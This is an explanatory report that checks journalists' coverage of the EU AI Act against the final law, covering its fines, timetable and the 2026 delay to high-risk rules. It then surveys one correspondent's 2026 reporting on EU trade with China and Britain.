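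The rules for general-purpose models are separate and have two levels. Radel-Cormann explained that all developers must provide technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. O'Carroll was broadly right about this level, writing that even the lower tier would require companies to disclose information about training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes Tudorache on "large, powerful AI models" and the "systemic risks" they might present, so negotiators were already using this language.

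The computing threshold also creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below it. O'Carroll wrote that an earlier text would have put all systems with more than 10,000 business users in the top category. That number remains in an annex to the Act, as one of the factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold.

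Bertuzzi's account is more accurate than O'Carroll's, but he also got some details wrong. He said that using a banned system would bring a minimum fine of €35 million, rising to 6.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, and warned that the numbers might change. The final Act sets no minimum, and for most companies it caps the fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Delays to the law

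O'Carroll wrote that the AI Act would not take effect until 2025 at the earliest. She was right if "take effect" means when companies have to comply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Bertuzzi expected most of the Act to apply in 2026, with the bans coming earlier. The final text matched this timetable and set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk rules.

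Companies complained about overlapping rules and red tape, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the law. In 2026 governments and MEPs agreed after nine hours of talks to delay the rules for high-risk AI, according to Gulf Daily News. A trilogue that was supposed to settle the matter had failed a week earlier, according to *AI Act Omnibus*, the law firm Bristows' summary of the deal. Gulf Daily News described the new version as "watered-down" and reported critics' view that Europe was giving in to the big technology companies. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, said the changes would reduce companies' administrative costs.

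Bristows listed the main changes:

- High-risk systems that stand alone, such as those used in education and employment, have until 2 December 2027 to comply.
- High-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.
- Companies have until 2 December 2026 to meet the requirements for watermarking AI-generated content.
- The EU will ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
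- Machinery will no longer come under the AI Act, since it has its own safety law. Siemens and the Dutch company ASML were among the businesses that had asked for this, Gulf Daily News reported.

The deal also narrowed the high-risk category. An AI system that only assists users or improves a product's performance won't count as a high-risk safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies that decide their system isn't high-risk will still have to register it if it is for one of the listed uses, although negotiators had considered dropping this requirement.

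Parliament and the governments still had to formally approve the agreement before 2 August 2026, or the original deadline would have taken effect. Neither Gulf Daily News nor Bristows covers the final votes, so these dates come from the political agreement and may differ from those in the adopted law.

### Trade with China and Britain

There is no evidence that O'Carroll covered the delay. Bridgehead Communications, whose media directory tracks health and social care coverage, described her in August 2026 as a "senior staff correspondent" writing about international trade, post-Brexit EU affairs and Anglo-Irish affairs. Bridgehead attributes the directory's biographies to the news outlets, so the title probably comes from the Guardian.

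Journalist.net's list of her work from June to August that year fits this description, though it also includes a by-election in Clacton and an emergency meeting of EU interior ministers about migrants crossing into Ceuta, a Spanish enclave in North Africa. She spent much of August on the Swedish residency cases. Her closest story to technology covered the EU's new fingerprint checks for travellers from outside the bloc. Ryanair and aviation groups wanted the EU to suspend or delay the checks because of airport queues, but the EU maintained that most airports were coping.

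Many of the trade stories were about cheap Chinese goods. The details here come from Journalist.net's summaries alone.

In June O'Carroll reported that the EU was halving its tariff-free quota for imported steel. US tariffs had diverted Chinese steel to Europe, and the EU wanted to protect its own producers. Thirteen countries with free-trade agreements got smaller cuts. Britain, one of them, got a quota of 2.14 million tonnes, about two-thirds of its previous level.

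The EU cut Tata Steel UK's tariff-free quota by 60%, much more than the cut for the UK as a whole. The EU sets separate quotas for different steel products, so a company that depends on one of the harder-hit products can lose more than the average. The new quotas created the biggest gap in UK–EU steel trade since Brexit.

The €3 customs charge on small parcels, which O'Carroll covered the same month, was also aimed mainly at China. Parcels worth less than €150 had been exempt from customs duty. EU officials said the resulting influx of cheap goods was hurting European shops and that many of the products failed safety standards. Because the charge is flat, it adds 50% to the cost of a €6 parcel but only 2.5% to a €120 one. Shein, the online fashion company, was considering distributing more of its goods from within Europe.

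O'Carroll also reported in June that the EU and China had agreed to three months of talks about the EU's €360 billion trade deficit. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, and Wang Wentao, China's commerce minister, were among the officials who committed to rebalancing trade and looking at export controls. A joint monitoring system would track sudden rises in imports and trigger political discussions. The EU had already tried tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but they had not reduced imports.

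Her July stories showed how difficult those talks would be. China's car exports exceeded a million in a month for the first time in June, and its total exports were up 27%. Volkswagen was planning to cut up to 50,000 jobs on top of the 37,000 already cut through voluntary schemes, though its supervisory board refused to close four German factories.

The EU's response to Chinese subsidies also threatened British carmakers. Under the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, vehicles and parts would have to be made in the EU to qualify for subsidies. Acea, the European carmakers' lobby group, asked for exemptions for the UK, Turkey and Morocco, because car companies had built supply chains through all three. BMW, Nissan and other manufacturers warned of stranded investments and possible plant closures. The headline on O'Carroll's story said the rules could be the "worst Brexit impact yet".
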